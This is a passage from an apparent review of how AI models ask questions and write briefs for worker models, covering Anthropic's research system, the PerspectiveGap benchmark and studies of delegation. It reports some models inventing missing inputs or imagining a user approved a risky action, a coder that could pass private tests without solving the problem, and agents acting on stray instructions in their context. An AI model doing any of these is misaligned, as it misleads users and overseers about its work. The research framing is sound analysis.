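where p is the chance that its best guess is wrong, L is the harm a wrong guess would do, and c is the cost of asking. This assumes that the user knows the answer. For the 38 guests, p is high because nothing in the lists shows which address is current, and L is considerable because people might miss the dinner. Asking in the morning takes a minute of the manager's time. If the agent stopped at midnight and waited for her to wake up, c would be a whole night's work, so it should finish everything else first and put the question in its report.

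Anthropic's advice for Fable 5 fits this rule. The guide recommends that the model stop for the user only before a destructive or irreversible action, when the scope of the job really changes, or when it needs something only the user can provide. Irreversible actions make L large, and the model can't lower p by looking further if only the user has the information. When nobody is watching, Anthropic suggests telling the model to go ahead with reversible steps that follow from the original request, because a question would only block the work.

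Models sometimes ask users too many questions and sometimes too few. Users complained that Opus 4.8 often paused to ask unnecessary questions, but in training Anthropic also saw it make up missing inputs or silently reinterpret a problem that seemed to contain a typo. Mythos 5 did the same in training, and users reported rare cases in which it imagined they had requested or approved a risky action. Making such models ask more or less often would fix one fault and worsen the other, so they need to get better at recognising which gaps matter.

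That is hard for a model that doesn't recognize when it lacks knowledge, as happened in Ackerman's game when models had to answer immediately. Under the rule, such a model sets p too low and finds nothing to ask about.

Some Claude models show signs of progress. Mythos 5.1 made up missing inputs less often than earlier Claude models in Anthropic's automated tests. When people came to Mythos Preview with an emotional problem, it asked what kind of support they wanted, whereas Opus 4.6 tended to give numbered advice right away. The question meets Anthropic's standard for a good one because only the user can answer it.

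None of these observations measures how well a model chooses its questions. To measure that, researchers could give a model the same job twice, once with an important detail and once without it, and compare how often it asks questions. If it asks equally often in both cases, it is asking out of habit rather than in response to the missing detail.

Users can also reduce the need for questions by explaining the purpose of a request. Anthropic advises them to tell Fable 5 what the larger task is, who it is for and what the result should make possible, because the model tends to do better when it doesn't have to guess the purpose.

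### People who allow for what the model knows

People who are better at judging what a model needs to be told seem to benefit more from using one. In Riedl and Weidmann (2026), *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, 667 people answered questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o raised the share of correct answers by an estimated 24 percentage points and Llama by 16. In the paper's 2025 version, the estimates were 29 and 23.

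One study measured people's theory of mind by having language models read each person's side of the conversation and score how far it took account of what the AI knew and could do. People with higher scores gained more from working with the AI. The benefit of a higher score, measured in log-odds of a correct answer, was 0.65 greater with the AI than alone (95% interval 0.02 to 1.26), so the effect is uncertain and could be very small. The score also had a rank correlation of 0.22 with the part of people's ability to work with the AI that their ability to work alone could not predict.

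Riedl and Weidmann found no clear link between the score and how well people did alone, but their estimate does not rule one out. More persuasively, the same person tended to get better answers from the AI on questions where their score was above their own average. A fixed trait, such as long experience with chatbots, would not produce that pattern.

But the scores come from the prompts, so a high score may just mean that someone wrote a good prompt, whether or not they thought about what the AI knew. The link held when Riedl and Weidmann controlled for the length, effort and readability of the prompts, but they acknowledge that they can't show theory of mind caused the gains.

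They also suggest that people adapted to the AI but the AI did not adapt to them. They would expect mutual adaptation to make some people do unusually well or badly on particular questions, beyond what their general ability and the questions' difficulty explain, but they found little sign of this. The inference is indirect because they did not measure whether the models changed their explanations for different people. Both models also date from 2024.

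## What does a worker model need to be told?

A worker usually needs to know the task, its purpose, the decisions the user has already made and what the other workers are doing. Developers usually list in the lead model's prompt what every brief must contain, rather than leaving the model to work this out. Such a list prevents common omissions, but it can't specify which facts matter in a particular case.

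### Anthropic's research system

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) is an early, detailed account of the problem. When a user asks a question, the lead model plans the research and saves the plan outside its context, because the software cuts off anything beyond 200,000 tokens. It then creates workers, typically three to five at a time, each with its own context. The workers search in parallel, evaluate what they find and report back. The lead model combines their reports and decides whether to create more workers.

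At first, the lead model could write instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One worker took this to mean the 2021 shortage of chips for cars, while two others both investigated supply chains in 2025. Each guess was reasonable, since there had been more than one shortage and no worker knew what the others were searching for. The workers had no way to coordinate, and the lead model couldn't redirect them once they had started.

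Anthropic then taught the lead model to include an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear task boundaries in every brief. It also added rules about effort, because early versions had created as many as 50 workers for simple questions. The rules set one worker making 3–10 tool calls for finding a simple fact, and two to four workers making 10–15 calls each for a direct comparison.

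With Claude Opus 4 as the lead model and Claude Sonnet 4 as the workers, the system did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone on an internal Anthropic evaluation. Anthropic has since replaced both models, and it gives only the relative gain, not the scores.

The gain is also weak evidence that the briefs helped. The system used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while a single agent used about four times as many. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Opus 4 might have closed much of the gap if it had used as many tokens as the team. Anthropic doesn't report how the same system performed with the old, short instructions, a comparison that would have shown what the better briefs added.

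### One instruction, three briefs

Suppose the user in June 2025 is a German company that makes thermostats and has to decide whether to buy a year's supply of chips in advance. It has uploaded a list of the three microcontrollers it uses, the small chips that run each thermostat. It has also mentioned that switching to a different chip would mean having the thermostat certified again. The lead model could replace "research the semiconductor shortage" with three briefs. The first worker gets this one:

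> Find out how long makers of household devices had to wait for microcontrollers in the chip shortage of 2020–2023, and how quickly the waits grew. The user makes thermostats and is deciding whether to buy a year's supply now. Other workers are covering today's market and future risks, so stop at the end of 2023. Leave out cars, except where carmakers' orders held up other buyers. Use company reports and distributors' figures, and use news articles only to find these. Return a table of waiting times by quarter, with a source for each figure. If you can't find a figure after 15 searches, leave the cell empty.

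The second worker looks at the present:

> Find out how long a buyer in Germany has to wait today for the three microcontrollers in /uploads/parts.csv, and how many are in stock. The user makes thermostats and is deciding whether to buy a year's supply now. Don't look for substitutes, because the user would have to recertify the thermostat. Other workers are covering the shortage of 2020–2023 and future risks. Use distributors' own websites. Return one row per chip, with the waiting time, the stock and the date you checked. If a site gives no waiting time, report that instead of estimating one.

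The third looks ahead:

> Find out what could make the three microcontrollers in /uploads/parts.csv hard to buy between now and the end of 2026, such as a factory closure or a new export rule. The user makes thermostats and is deciding whether to buy a year's supply now. Other workers are covering the shortage of 2020–2023 and today's market. Leave out the advanced chips used for AI, unless they compete for the same production lines. Use manufacturers' notices and government documents. Return up to five real risks, most serious first, with a source for each, and separate announced changes from forecasts.

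Each line fills a gap in what the workers know.

| Line | What the worker would not know without it |
|---|---|
| The question and its dates | Which shortage the lead model means |
| The user makes thermostats and is deciding whether to buy | What the answer is for, and so which facts matter |
| Other workers are covering the rest | That there are other workers, and where its own part ends |
| Leave out cars, or chips for AI | Which neighbouring topics are of no use to the user |
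| /uploads/parts.csv | That the file exists. The worker could open it but has no reason to look for it |
| Don't look for substitutes | A limit that the user mentioned only in conversation |
| Which sources to use | How good the evidence has to be. Anthropic's early agents preferred pages written to rank well in search engines over academic papers |
| The table, rows or list | How the lead model plans to combine the three reports |
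| When to leave a gap | What counts as finished. Anthropic's early agents sometimes searched endlessly for sources that didn't exist |

Without the line about substitutes, the second worker might report that a similar chip is available tomorrow, and the lead model might pass this on as good news.

The briefs don't explain what a microcontroller is or how to search the web, because the workers know this from their training. Every brief repeats the line about thermostats because no worker sees another's brief. Each brief is about 100 words, which is very little compared with the search results a worker will read.

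### How other systems ask for the same things

Some systems make the lead model consider what a worker should know by requiring it to write the context separately from the instruction. In *AORCHESTRA* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the lead model can't do any of the work itself. To create a worker, it has to fill in four fields: the instruction, the context, the tools and the model that will do the job.

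One question was how many of a set of twelve zodiac figures in a 2015 exhibition at the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York have a visible hand. Every worker started fresh, so it could learn what earlier workers had found only from the lead model. In its first brief, the lead model suggested some catalogue numbers. The worker found that they belonged to unrelated drawings, so in the second brief the lead model warned the next worker not to use them. The fifth worker ran out of time, but it had found that the snake's hands were hidden in its sleeves, and the lead model included this in the context for the sixth. After ten attempts, the lead model gave the right answer, 11.

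Ruan and colleagues also varied the context field on 50 questions from GAIA, a test that requires searching the web and working with files. Their scores at each level of difficulty imply that the system answered 42 questions correctly when workers got only an instruction, 42 when they got the lead model's whole context, and 46 when the lead model chose what to pass on. (Two of the three averages they report are slightly higher than these counts imply.) A difference of four questions could be chance, though it makes sense that both too little and too much context would hurt.

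*MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead puts a rule in the lead model's prompt that every brief must be self-contained and include the reasons for the task, the background, any limits, the expected result and how to judge it. In one of its 166 office tasks, the lead model picks five research papers and assigns one to each of five workers. The reference plan for this task requires the lead model to write out each paper's title and identifier, and never to send a worker only a label such as "paper row 3". The worker has never seen the table, so it couldn't tell which paper the label refers to, just as the charity's manager couldn't tell what "Type B" meant.

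*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) turned similar requirements into marking criteria. A judge model gives the lead model a high mark for delegation if each worker has a specific role that doesn't overlap with the other workers' roles, a concrete and limited task, and a model suited to that task. Roles such as "help me think" and "check this" lose marks.

Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, recommends a six-part brief for Claude Code, Anthropic's software for coding agents. According to Anthropic's documentation, the lead model passes only the brief to a fresh worker, so the brief has to include any file paths, error messages and decisions the worker needs. Ding and colleagues name OpenAI's Codex and the code editor Cursor as other products in which workers have separate contexts.

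| Source | What the brief should contain | Does it ask for background? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's research system | Objective, output format, tools and sources, boundaries | Not directly |
| Ruan and colleagues | Instruction and context, with tools and model chosen separately | Yes, in its own field |
| Ding and colleagues | Reasons, background, limits, expected result, how to judge it | Yes |
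| Soldani | Exact question, permitted sources, permitted tools and actions, return format, success criteria, when to stop and report uncertainty | Only through the sources |
| Gao and colleagues | Specific role, limited task, suitable model | Not directly |

Gao and colleagues' criteria also cover what the worker is good at, which the others mostly leave out. Their lead model sees a description of each available worker model. In a further experiment, it also got notes drawn from earlier runs. Removing the notes on each model's strengths and weaknesses lowered its average score on four tasks by 2.5 points, compared with 1.2 for removing general workflows and 1.8 for removing practical tips. When they repeated some runs, scores typically varied by about a point, so the ranking of the three is uncertain.

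### When a rule can stand in for a model of the worker

A rule in the prompt works because no fresh worker has seen the conversation. The developer knows this and writes a list of headings for the brief, so the lead model only has to fill them in. It doesn't have to work out what information this particular worker has. Similarly, a bystander who tells everyone where everything is doesn't have to work out what Sally believes. A complete brief is therefore weak evidence that the lead model has reasoned about the worker.

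The headings may also prompt the lead model to include facts it would otherwise omit. Gu and colleagues found that models often correctly inferred that Mary hadn't seen the mould but used this fact only when the prompt included it. A heading such as "decisions the user has made" might have a similar effect.

But the headings in Soldani's brief don't show which facts belong under them. For the clinic's calendar, the lead model could follow all six parts of the brief. It could ask why some appointments show an hour late, name the files to look at, allow the worker to edit them, ask for a summary of the changes, define success as passing the tests, and tell the worker to stop if the cause is unclear. The tests can't detect the fault, though, so the worker would report success whether or not it had fixed it. To avoid this, the lead model has to think about what the worker will conclude when the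 tests pass.

A fixed rule also fails when workers start with different information. Soldani writes that an ordinary worker in Claude Code receives the project's standing instructions and a summary of the state of its files. According to Anthropic's documentation, two built-in kinds of worker, for exploring and planning, start without either, which makes them faster and cheaper. If the standing instructions forbid changes to the billing system, an ordinary worker will receive that instruction, but a planning worker may propose such a change unless the brief mentions the ban.

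People who use these systems sometimes add their own rules. Willison (2026) describes one, in use in July, that requires the lead model to pass routine coding to cheaper models with "a self-contained prompt" and to review the result. The lead model keeps design and anything that needs a lot of judgement. The review could catch some omissions from the prompt, but only those the lead model detects from the result.

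An agent can also learn what to tell a reader from experience instead of a rule. Anthropic had an agent try out a badly described tool dozens of times and then rewrite the description, after which other agents completed their tasks in 40% less time. The trials had shown the agent where a newcomer goes wrong. Running that many trials makes sense for a description that thousands of agents will read, but not for a brief that only one worker will use.

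Ruan and colleagues instead trained a small lead model, Qwen3-8B, on 2,000 recorded examples of a stronger model creating workers, and its score on GAIA rose from 57% to 68%. But it also made 56% more attempts after training, so better briefs may explain only part of the gain.

### Copying the conversation

The lead model can avoid choosing what to pass on by giving the worker everything. In Claude Code, a worker called a fork starts with a copy of the whole conversation. In the clinic example, a fork would already have the information about the billing system and the misleading tests.

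This costs more because each fork has to read the whole conversation. If that is 100,000 tokens long, five forks start with 500,000 tokens in total, compared with about 1,000 for five fresh workers with 200-token briefs. Forks can reuse some of the computation already done on the shared text, which lowers the price, but they run on the same model as the lead, so the work can't go to a cheaper one. The clinic's fork would also receive the patient's name and telephone number, which it doesn't need.

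A fork is a poor choice for checking work because it starts with a copy of the conversation that produced the work, including the reasoning behind every decision it is supposed to question. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* advises users who want an unbiased view to ask for a worker that hasn't seen the discussion. Soldani warns that the lead model can now start a fork on its own by default, so a user who asks for a check may get one from a fork.

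### Resuming a worker or letting it ask

Claude Code can also resume a finished worker with all its earlier searches, results and reasoning, which suits follow-up questions. The worker that looked up the three microcontrollers could repeat the task a week later if told only "Check again". Schmid (2026), in *How Agents Manage Other Agents*, describes lead models that keep a group of workers going in this way. He says this used to be too fragile but became practical as models got better at planning and following instructions.

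But a resumed worker's context doesn't include what the lead model has learned in the meantime. If the user has since decided to use a different chip, the worker will check the old one unless the new brief mentions the change. The worker also keeps any wrong assumptions it made earlier, and its context gets longer each time it resumes.

If a worker can ask questions, the brief doesn't have to be complete. Questions restore some of the repair that Clark and Brennan describe in conversation. Claude Code lets some workers message other agents, and a worker can also stop and report what is missing. Ruan and colleagues' workers can report partial progress too, but the reply goes to a new worker. In their command-line tasks, the new worker starts on a fresh machine without the earlier work, so the brief has to list the steps to repeat.

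Questions take time and can distract the other agents, as updates did in early versions of Anthropic's research system. Asking also helps only with gaps the worker notices. A worker that can't find the file with the part numbers will probably ask where it is. Nothing prompts the worker at the clinic to ask about the billing system, because correcting the stored records looks like the obvious fix.

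### Using no worker at all

If the lead model does the job itself, it has nothing to hand off. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* (January 2026) recommends starting with a single agent, because some teams spent months building elaborate systems and then found that better prompts for one agent worked as well. Several agents typically used 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on the same task. In one experiment with separate agents for planning, writing, testing and reviewing code, the agents used more tokens on coordination than on the work.

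When a job needs several agents, Anthropic advises dividing it by the information each one needs. The agent that writes a feature should also write its tests, because its context already includes why the feature works as it does. Research on the Asian and European markets can go to separate agents, because neither needs the other's findings.

Models don't always judge well when to use a worker. Ding and colleagues considered a single agent efficient enough for 77 of their tasks, but GPT-5.6 Sol used workers on 94% of these, compared with 30% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 17% for Kimi K3. Across all the tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol cost an average of $4.20 more per task and solved fewer tasks when it could use workers than when it couldn't.

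Better delegation doesn't remove the extra cost. When Ding and colleagues gave DeepSeek V4 Flash their own plan for dividing up each task, it solved about as many tasks as it did alone, in somewhat fewer steps. But its completed tasks cost about three times as much by their measure.

Better models may need fewer workers. Notes on jc-aiwiki, which seem to summarise a talk by someone at Anthropic, recommend having the lead model take over workers' tasks as models improve, and keeping workers mainly for parallel work and for checks by an agent that didn't write the work being checked. Claude Opus 5 uses workers more readily than earlier models did, so Anthropic now instructs it in Claude Code's standard prompt not to use them unless someone asks.

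Using a single agent instead of workers also has drawbacks. In Anthropic's 2025 tests, a single agent failed to find all the board members of the technology companies in the S&P 500 because it had to search for them one after another. Everything a single agent looks up also stays in its context and can make its later answers worse. Anthropic gives the example of a customer-service agent that needs to check an order while diagnosing a fault. The full order history takes up more than 2,000 tokens, but a worker could read it and return only the 50 to 100 that are relevant.

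## Can models write the right brief for each worker?

In mid-2026, leading models could usually tell which worker needed which information, but they rarely got a whole set of briefs exactly right. The main evidence comes from PerspectiveGap, a test in which the average model got the whole set right 17% of the time and the best model, GPT-5.5, did so 62% of the time. In many of the mistakes, the model told a worker something it didn't need, and it is unclear how much harm that does.

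### Sorting information between workers

*PerspectiveGap* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 commercial models on 110 scenarios. In each scenario, a user describes a team of two to six workers with different roles and asks the model to prepare their briefs from a shuffled list of pieces of text, such as background on the task or rules for one of the workers. Each worker should get only the pieces it needs, and some pieces belong in several briefs. One piece is a distractor, a passage of general advice on writing prompts that may help the model write the briefs but is of no use to the workers.

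The model either lists the numbers of the pieces each worker should get (the assigning format) or writes out the briefs (the writing format). According to EvalScope's *PerspectiveGap Prompt Writing*, which documents a toolkit for running such tests, the instructions for the writing format allow short linking text between the pieces. The task is therefore closer to assembling a brief than to composing one.

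The whole request averages about 11,400 characters, roughly four pages, and includes the rule that each worker should get only what it needs. The model doesn't have to notice, hours into a job, that it has information a worker lacks. The test also doesn't vary what information the workers already have, so it covers only half of the judgement a lead model has to make.

Ten of the scenarios are hand-written, each with a different team structure. The other 100 apply the same structures to fields such as medicine, tax and art authentication. Every model did each scenario twice in each format, with the pieces in a different order.

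### A team of five

In one scenario, five workers solve mathematical optimisation problems, which could include finding the cheapest delivery routes. A theorist analyses the problem in one file, while a coder writes a program and records its results in another. The two read each other's files before revising. Each file has its own reviewer, and a dispatcher makes the two sides take turns. The list contains twelve useful pieces and the distractor. The table shows Sun and colleagues' answer key.

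| Worker | Pieces it should get |
|---|---|
| Dispatcher | How to run the turns |
| Theorist | Background, what to deliver, theory toolbox, theorist's workflow, what to report back |
| Theory reviewer | Background, theory toolbox, how to review the theory, how to score, what to report back |
| Coder | Background, what to deliver, how to write up the solution, coder's workflow, what to report back |
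| Code reviewer | Background, how to review the code, how to score, what to report back |

The model decides whether to include each of 13 pieces in each of five workers' briefs, which makes 65 yes-or-no decisions. The answer key has 20 "yes" answers and 45 "no" answers.

The model has to consider what each worker would do with a piece, because sorting the pieces by topic doesn't work. The piece on reviewing the theory belongs only to the reviewer, since the theorist's job is to produce the analysis. The piece on reporting back covers what the other four should put in their reports, so the dispatcher, who receives the reports, doesn't need it. Sun and colleagues also scored some crude methods, such as giving every worker everything or matching role names to the headings of the pieces, and none of them passed any scenario.

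### How the scoring works

To pass a scenario, the model must give every worker exactly the pieces in the answer key. Sun and colleagues call this a strict pass and also report several measures that give partial credit. Suppose the key contains 8 inclusions, and the model makes 7 of them but also adds 2 pieces where they don't belong. It fails the strict pass but can still earn partial credit on the other measures.

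| Measure | What it shows | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of the required inclusions that the model made | 7 / 8 | 0.88 |
| Precision | Share of the model's inclusions that were right | 7 / 9 | 0.78 |
| Net score | Right inclusions minus both kinds of error, relative to the number required | (7 − 1 − 2) / 8 | 0.5 |
| Leakage | Number of wrong additions | 2 | 2 |
| Strict pass | Whether everything was right | – | Fail |

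Even a low error rate produces many strict fails. A model that makes each of 20 required inclusions with 95% probability gets all of them right only 36% of the time, since 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36, and that is before it adds anything wrong. In a scenario with 7 required inclusions, the same model would get them all right 70% of the time. Sun and colleagues describe the relationship with a simplified formula. If all decisions are equally hard and n of them must be right, then

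share of strict passes = ((1 + net score) / 2)ⁿ

A net score of 0.9 with an n of 20 again gives 36%, so models can average 17% on the strict score and still get most of their decisions right. In the assigning format, the 33 models made about 85% of the required inclusions on average.

### The results

The table shows eight of the models and the average of all 33. The last two columns apply to the writing format.

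| Model | Assigning: passed (%) | Writing: passed (%) | Average (%) | Coverage (%) | Times it passed on the distractor, per 100 scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55.5 | 68.6 | 62.0 | 92.8 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 43.6 | 41.8 | 42.7 | 90.2 | 14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26.4 | 45.0 | 35.7 | 94.8 | 25 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 37.3 | 26.8 | 32.0 | 95.4 | 71 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 38.6 | 24.1 | 31.4 | 93.9 | 65 |
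| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20.0 | 23.6 | 21.8 | 63.9 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7 | 10.0 | 13.9 | 94.2 | 86 |
| GPT-5.4 | 25.5 | 2.3 | 13.9 | 95.6 | 175 |
| All 33 models | 18.6 | 15.8 | 17.2 | 80.2 | 66 |

A model can pass the distractor to several workers, so the last column can exceed 100.

GPT-5.5 did far better than the other models, including OpenAI's later GPT-5.6 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which played the Schelling task almost perfectly when its partner didn't know its profession, passed about a fifth of the scenarios here. Success in a short game with one partner doesn't seem to mean that a model can keep several workers' needs separate.

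Sun and colleagues single out Opus 4.8 as a model that is good at programming but notably weak at writing briefs, and they conclude that writing briefs is a separate ability. But the strict score exaggerates the weakness. In the writing format, Opus 4.8 ranked 19th of 33 by strict passes but fifth by net score. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had a slightly lower net score but passed more than twice as many scenarios. Opus 4.8 made few mistakes per scenario, but it made them in most scenarios.

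The public *PerspectiveGap Leaderboard* lists only the 27 models that Sun and colleagues first tested. As of early December 2026, there seem to be no results for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, and nobody seems to have published a detailed reply. Improvements by later models will need careful interpretation because the answers are public. Bud Ecosystem's *Dataset Card for PerspectiveGap*, a copy of the original description, tells developers not to train on the answers, but a model may still encounter them.

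### Assigning and writing

The assigning format mainly tests whether the model can work out who needs what, and the writing format tests whether it acts on that. GPT-5.5 did better at writing than at assigning. Its coverage was lower (92.8% versus 96.2%), meaning it left out more of what workers needed, but its precision was higher (99.0% versus 96.2%), meaning it added less that they didn't need.

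Nineteen of the other 32 models did better at assigning than at writing. GPT-5.4 had the largest drop, from 25.5% when assigning to 2.3% when writing, even though it had the highest coverage when writing. It failed because it added too much, and it passed on the distractor nearly four times as often as when assigning. Fable 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro also passed it on more often when writing. Advice on writing prompts may seem more relevant to a model that is writing one.

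This looks like the gap between inferring and acting that Gu and colleagues found with the mouldy crisps. The comparison is imperfect, though, because a program has to find the pieces in the written briefs and can make mistakes that are impossible when the model just lists numbers.

### Five kinds of failure

The simplest failure is passing on the distractor, which is advice useful only to whoever writes the prompts. When assigning, the average model did this 72 times per 100 scenarios. Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that models don't reliably reason from the worker's point of view.

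They consider it more serious when a model gives one worker a piece meant for another. If a coder's brief includes the private tests that a reviewer will use, the coder can write a program that passes those tests without solving the problem. In the assigning format, the models together averaged 218 wrong additions per 100 scenarios, so about two thirds were misplaced pieces rather than the distractor.

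Separating these two errors changes how the leading models compare. GPT-5.5, the winner, made 49 wrong additions per 100 scenarios, and only 2 of them were the distractor. Fable 5 made 40, and 38 were the distractor. Fable 5 therefore did better than GPT-5.5 on the error that Sun and colleagues consider more serious, because it almost never gave a piece to the wrong worker. The same seems to be true of Opus 4.8, whose coverage and precision imply about 74 wrong additions per 100 scenarios, 73 of them the distractor.

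The Claude models kept the workers' roles apart very well but tended to give every worker tips on writing prompts. In the one scenario that EvalScope prints, the tips are about how to prompt Claude. A Claude model may have assumed that the workers were Claude too and that the tips were about them, but nobody has tested this.

Models also confused which worker was responsible for which file. In one team structure, a planning pair writes PLAN.md and a coding pair writes SOLUTION.md. Two of the pieces give nearly parallel instructions for handing over these files, and models sent them to a wrong worker in 24% and 27% of cases. The rates were only 1% and 8% in a variant with several candidates working side by side, so the error rate depends heavily on team structure.

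Models also made the opposite mistake, leaving out background that several workers needed. Depending on the team structure, they omitted it from 12–39% of the briefs for workers who produce something and from 17–45% of the briefs for reviewers. The rates for producers were mostly close to the general rate of omission, but the rates for reviewers were higher in nine of the ten structures. Models may assume that a reviewer needs only the rules for reviewing, although it is hard to judge work without knowing its purpose.

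Sun and colleagues call the last kind of failure a "bootstrap paradox". Some models put the instruction to read a file inside that file, so the worker sees it only after opening the file. Others forbid something the worker would never have thought of, which may put the idea into its context. A ban is worth including only if the worker might otherwise do what it forbids, as with the clinic's stored records. Sun and colleagues don't report how often either mistake occurred.

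### Examples, notes and more reasoning

Sun and colleagues tested whether examples would raise the scores by showing three of the weaker models one or two solved scenarios before a new one. One example raised the number of scenarios Gemini 3.5 Flash passed by eight out of ten with two workers and by three out of ten with three workers. With five workers, it gained little or nothing. Gemini had passed only 0.9% of scenarios in the main writing test, and its gains indicate that it could sort pieces for a small team but had not understood how strictly to apply the rule. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini passed none of these scenarios, with or without examples.

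Next, the same three models had to list which pieces each worker needed and why before they wrote the briefs. The scoring program ignored the list. None of the models did better with this step added. Haiku 4.5 stayed at 2.7%, and the other two fell from 1.8% to zero. Gemini 3.5 Flash almost stopped passing the distractor on to workers, but Haiku 4.5 and the third model did so about twice as often as before.

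In Ackerman's game, by contrast, the best models were almost perfect when they reasoned in writing. The difference may lie in the models, since his weaker ones also gained little from having the facts listed for them. Nobody has reported how such a list affects a model like Fable 5. Having to give a reason might help it notice that a coder has no use for tips on prompting.

Sun and colleagues also varied how much two models reasoned, and both did best with a medium amount. GPT-5.5 passed 53% of scenarios with low effort, 63% with medium effort and 53% with high effort. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 0% to 17% and then to 7%. There were only 30 scenarios, so GPT-5.5's gain at medium effort was just three scenarios and could easily be chance. Still, the results suggest that more reasoning doesn't reliably produce better briefs, since Sonnet 4.6 relayed the distractor more often with high effort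 than with low.

### Who decides what a worker needs?

PerspectiveGap counts an omission or an addition as a mistake only because it differs from the answer key. Its five creators wrote the key and checked it among themselves, but they haven't measured whether outsiders would agree with it.

In the scenario that EvalScope prints, a coder looks for security flaws in blockchain software, and a reviewer decides which of the coder's findings count. One piece of information is a warning that the software has run for years, so anything obvious would already have been found, and the valuable flaws are in unexpected interactions. The answer key assigns this warning only to the coder. A lead model could reasonably give it to the reviewer too, since the reviewer must judge whether a finding is worth reporting. The key is also defensible, because a reviewer who had read the warning might dismiss a real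 flaw for looking too obvious. A model that includes the warning in both briefs fails the whole scenario.

The scenario with five workers contains a similar choice. The theory reviewer gets the theorist's toolbox to judge the analysis, but the code reviewer doesn't get the coder's rules for writing up the solution, which include keeping the file short. A reviewer who doesn't know this rule may ask for more detail. Even one debatable inclusion per scenario would make many strict fails a matter of opinion.

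Paraphrase is a smaller problem. In the writing format, the program searches for wording specific to each piece, so it can miss pieces that the model has paraphrased well, including misplaced ones. When people checked 716 samples, they agreed with the program on 712, and it had detected 99.4% of the pieces they found in the briefs. But strict scoring magnifies this error too. With 20 required inclusions, a 0.6% miss rate would fail roughly one perfect set in eight, though this estimate is based on about three missed pieces.

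### Is it wrong to tell a worker too much?

Sun and colleagues evaluated only the briefs and never ran the workers, so their scores don't show which mistakes would have affected the work. Omissions can harm the work. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) describes software that failed because the lead model left needed details out of its briefs. The case against including unneeded information is weaker and depends on the kind of information.

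Irrelevant text does little harm on average, at least to strong models. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put about 10,000 tokens of made-up words in front of exam questions. GPT-5.5's accuracy changed by no more than 0.9 percentage points on any of four tests. Accuracy on individual questions changed more, but the gains and losses mostly cancelled out. On the worst-affected tenth of questions, GPT-5.5's accuracy fell by up to 12 points and Mistral Large 3's by up to 53, after a correction for chance.

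A worker usually does its job only once, so a bad result matters even if other cases come out better. But 10,000 tokens is far more than a stray paragraph of advice, and Zhang and colleagues found that the effect tended to grow with length. More reasoning partly reduced it. Smaller models are more at risk. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports a 64.2% drop in performance for an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 when random documents accompanied the task. Lead models often pass work to cheaper models, so a brief may distract the worker even if it wouldn't distract the lead model.

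Extra text also makes models slower and more expensive to run. In *Scientific Agents*, Kassis (2026) gave Gemini 3.8 Flash detailed profiles of the profession that suited each question. On nine sets of science questions, accuracy fell by 0.6 points, which could be chance, while each answer cost 2.2 to 4.5 times as much. On 60 bioinformatics problems that required tools, the success rate fell from 57% to 47%, mainly because the model ran out of tokens or time more often.

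Text that looks like an instruction is riskier than text that is useless. *No More, No Less* (2026) tested command-line agents and found them 9 to 19 points more likely to act on a stray instruction if it appeared next to a useful hint. The instruction only had to resemble part of the job. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) tested models with leftover comments and copied conversations in reference material, and reported that larger models resisted such text less well. Part of a brief meant for another worker closely resembles this kind of text, because it is a genuine instruction, concerns the same project and appears among the recipient's own instructions. For example, a theorist that receives the scoring rules might start to score its own analysis.

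Some information is wrong to pass on even if the worker would do better with it. A coder given the private tests would probably get a higher score, but the score would no longer be a fair measure of its code.

Some developers choose to share everything with workers. *Harness as a Language* (2026), a framework for building agents, instructs a lead model to give each worker its entire history, and that of the agent before it, so that no work gets lost. The worker at first sees only part of the earlier agent's history and searches the rest for what it needs. This avoids omission and clutter if the worker recognizes that there is something to look for, but it would also give the worker the private tests. Ruan and colleagues compared workers given full context with workers given selected context, and found that those with selected context did only slightly better.

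A lead model that isn't sure whether a worker needs a piece should therefore compare the costs. It makes sense to include a piece when

q × M > d

where q is the chance that the worker needs it, M is the harm if it is missing, and d is the harm of including it. For a short paragraph of background, d is close to zero, so the model should include it even if q is low. For private tests, d is so large that the model should leave them out even if they would be useful. The strict score treats both additions as the same mistake.

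If the scoring didn't penalize unneeded pieces, GPT-5.5 would lose its lead in the writing format, because nine models had higher coverage. That scoring would have its own flaw, since a model could get full marks by copying everything to everyone. The models would also still fall short. A model with 96% coverage, about the best any model achieved, would include every required piece in roughly 44% of scenarios that require 20 pieces.

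Researchers could measure d directly by running the workers twice, once with the briefs from the answer key and once with the same briefs plus one extra item, such as the prompting tips, another worker's instructions or the private tests.

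## Why can handing a task to another model lower accuracy?

When a model hands over a task, it may change the question as it writes the brief, and the worker may leave out of its report something the lead model needed. In a November 2026 test on factual questions, delegation lowered accuracy only slightly when the facts were older than the models' training, but by about ten percentage points when they were newer. Delegation can also raise accuracy a great deal, but mostly on long tasks or ones that divide into independent parts.

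### Old facts and new facts

Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delegation*, gave models questions that each ask for one or more separate facts, such as the release years of five books. They compared four set-ups:

- No tools: the model answers from memory.
- Single agent: the model searches the web and opens pages itself.
- Forced delegation: a lead model splits up the question and sends each part to a worker, which can search the web. The lead model can't search, and it sees only the workers' final answers.
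- Optional delegation: the same, except that the lead model may answer any part it thinks it knows.

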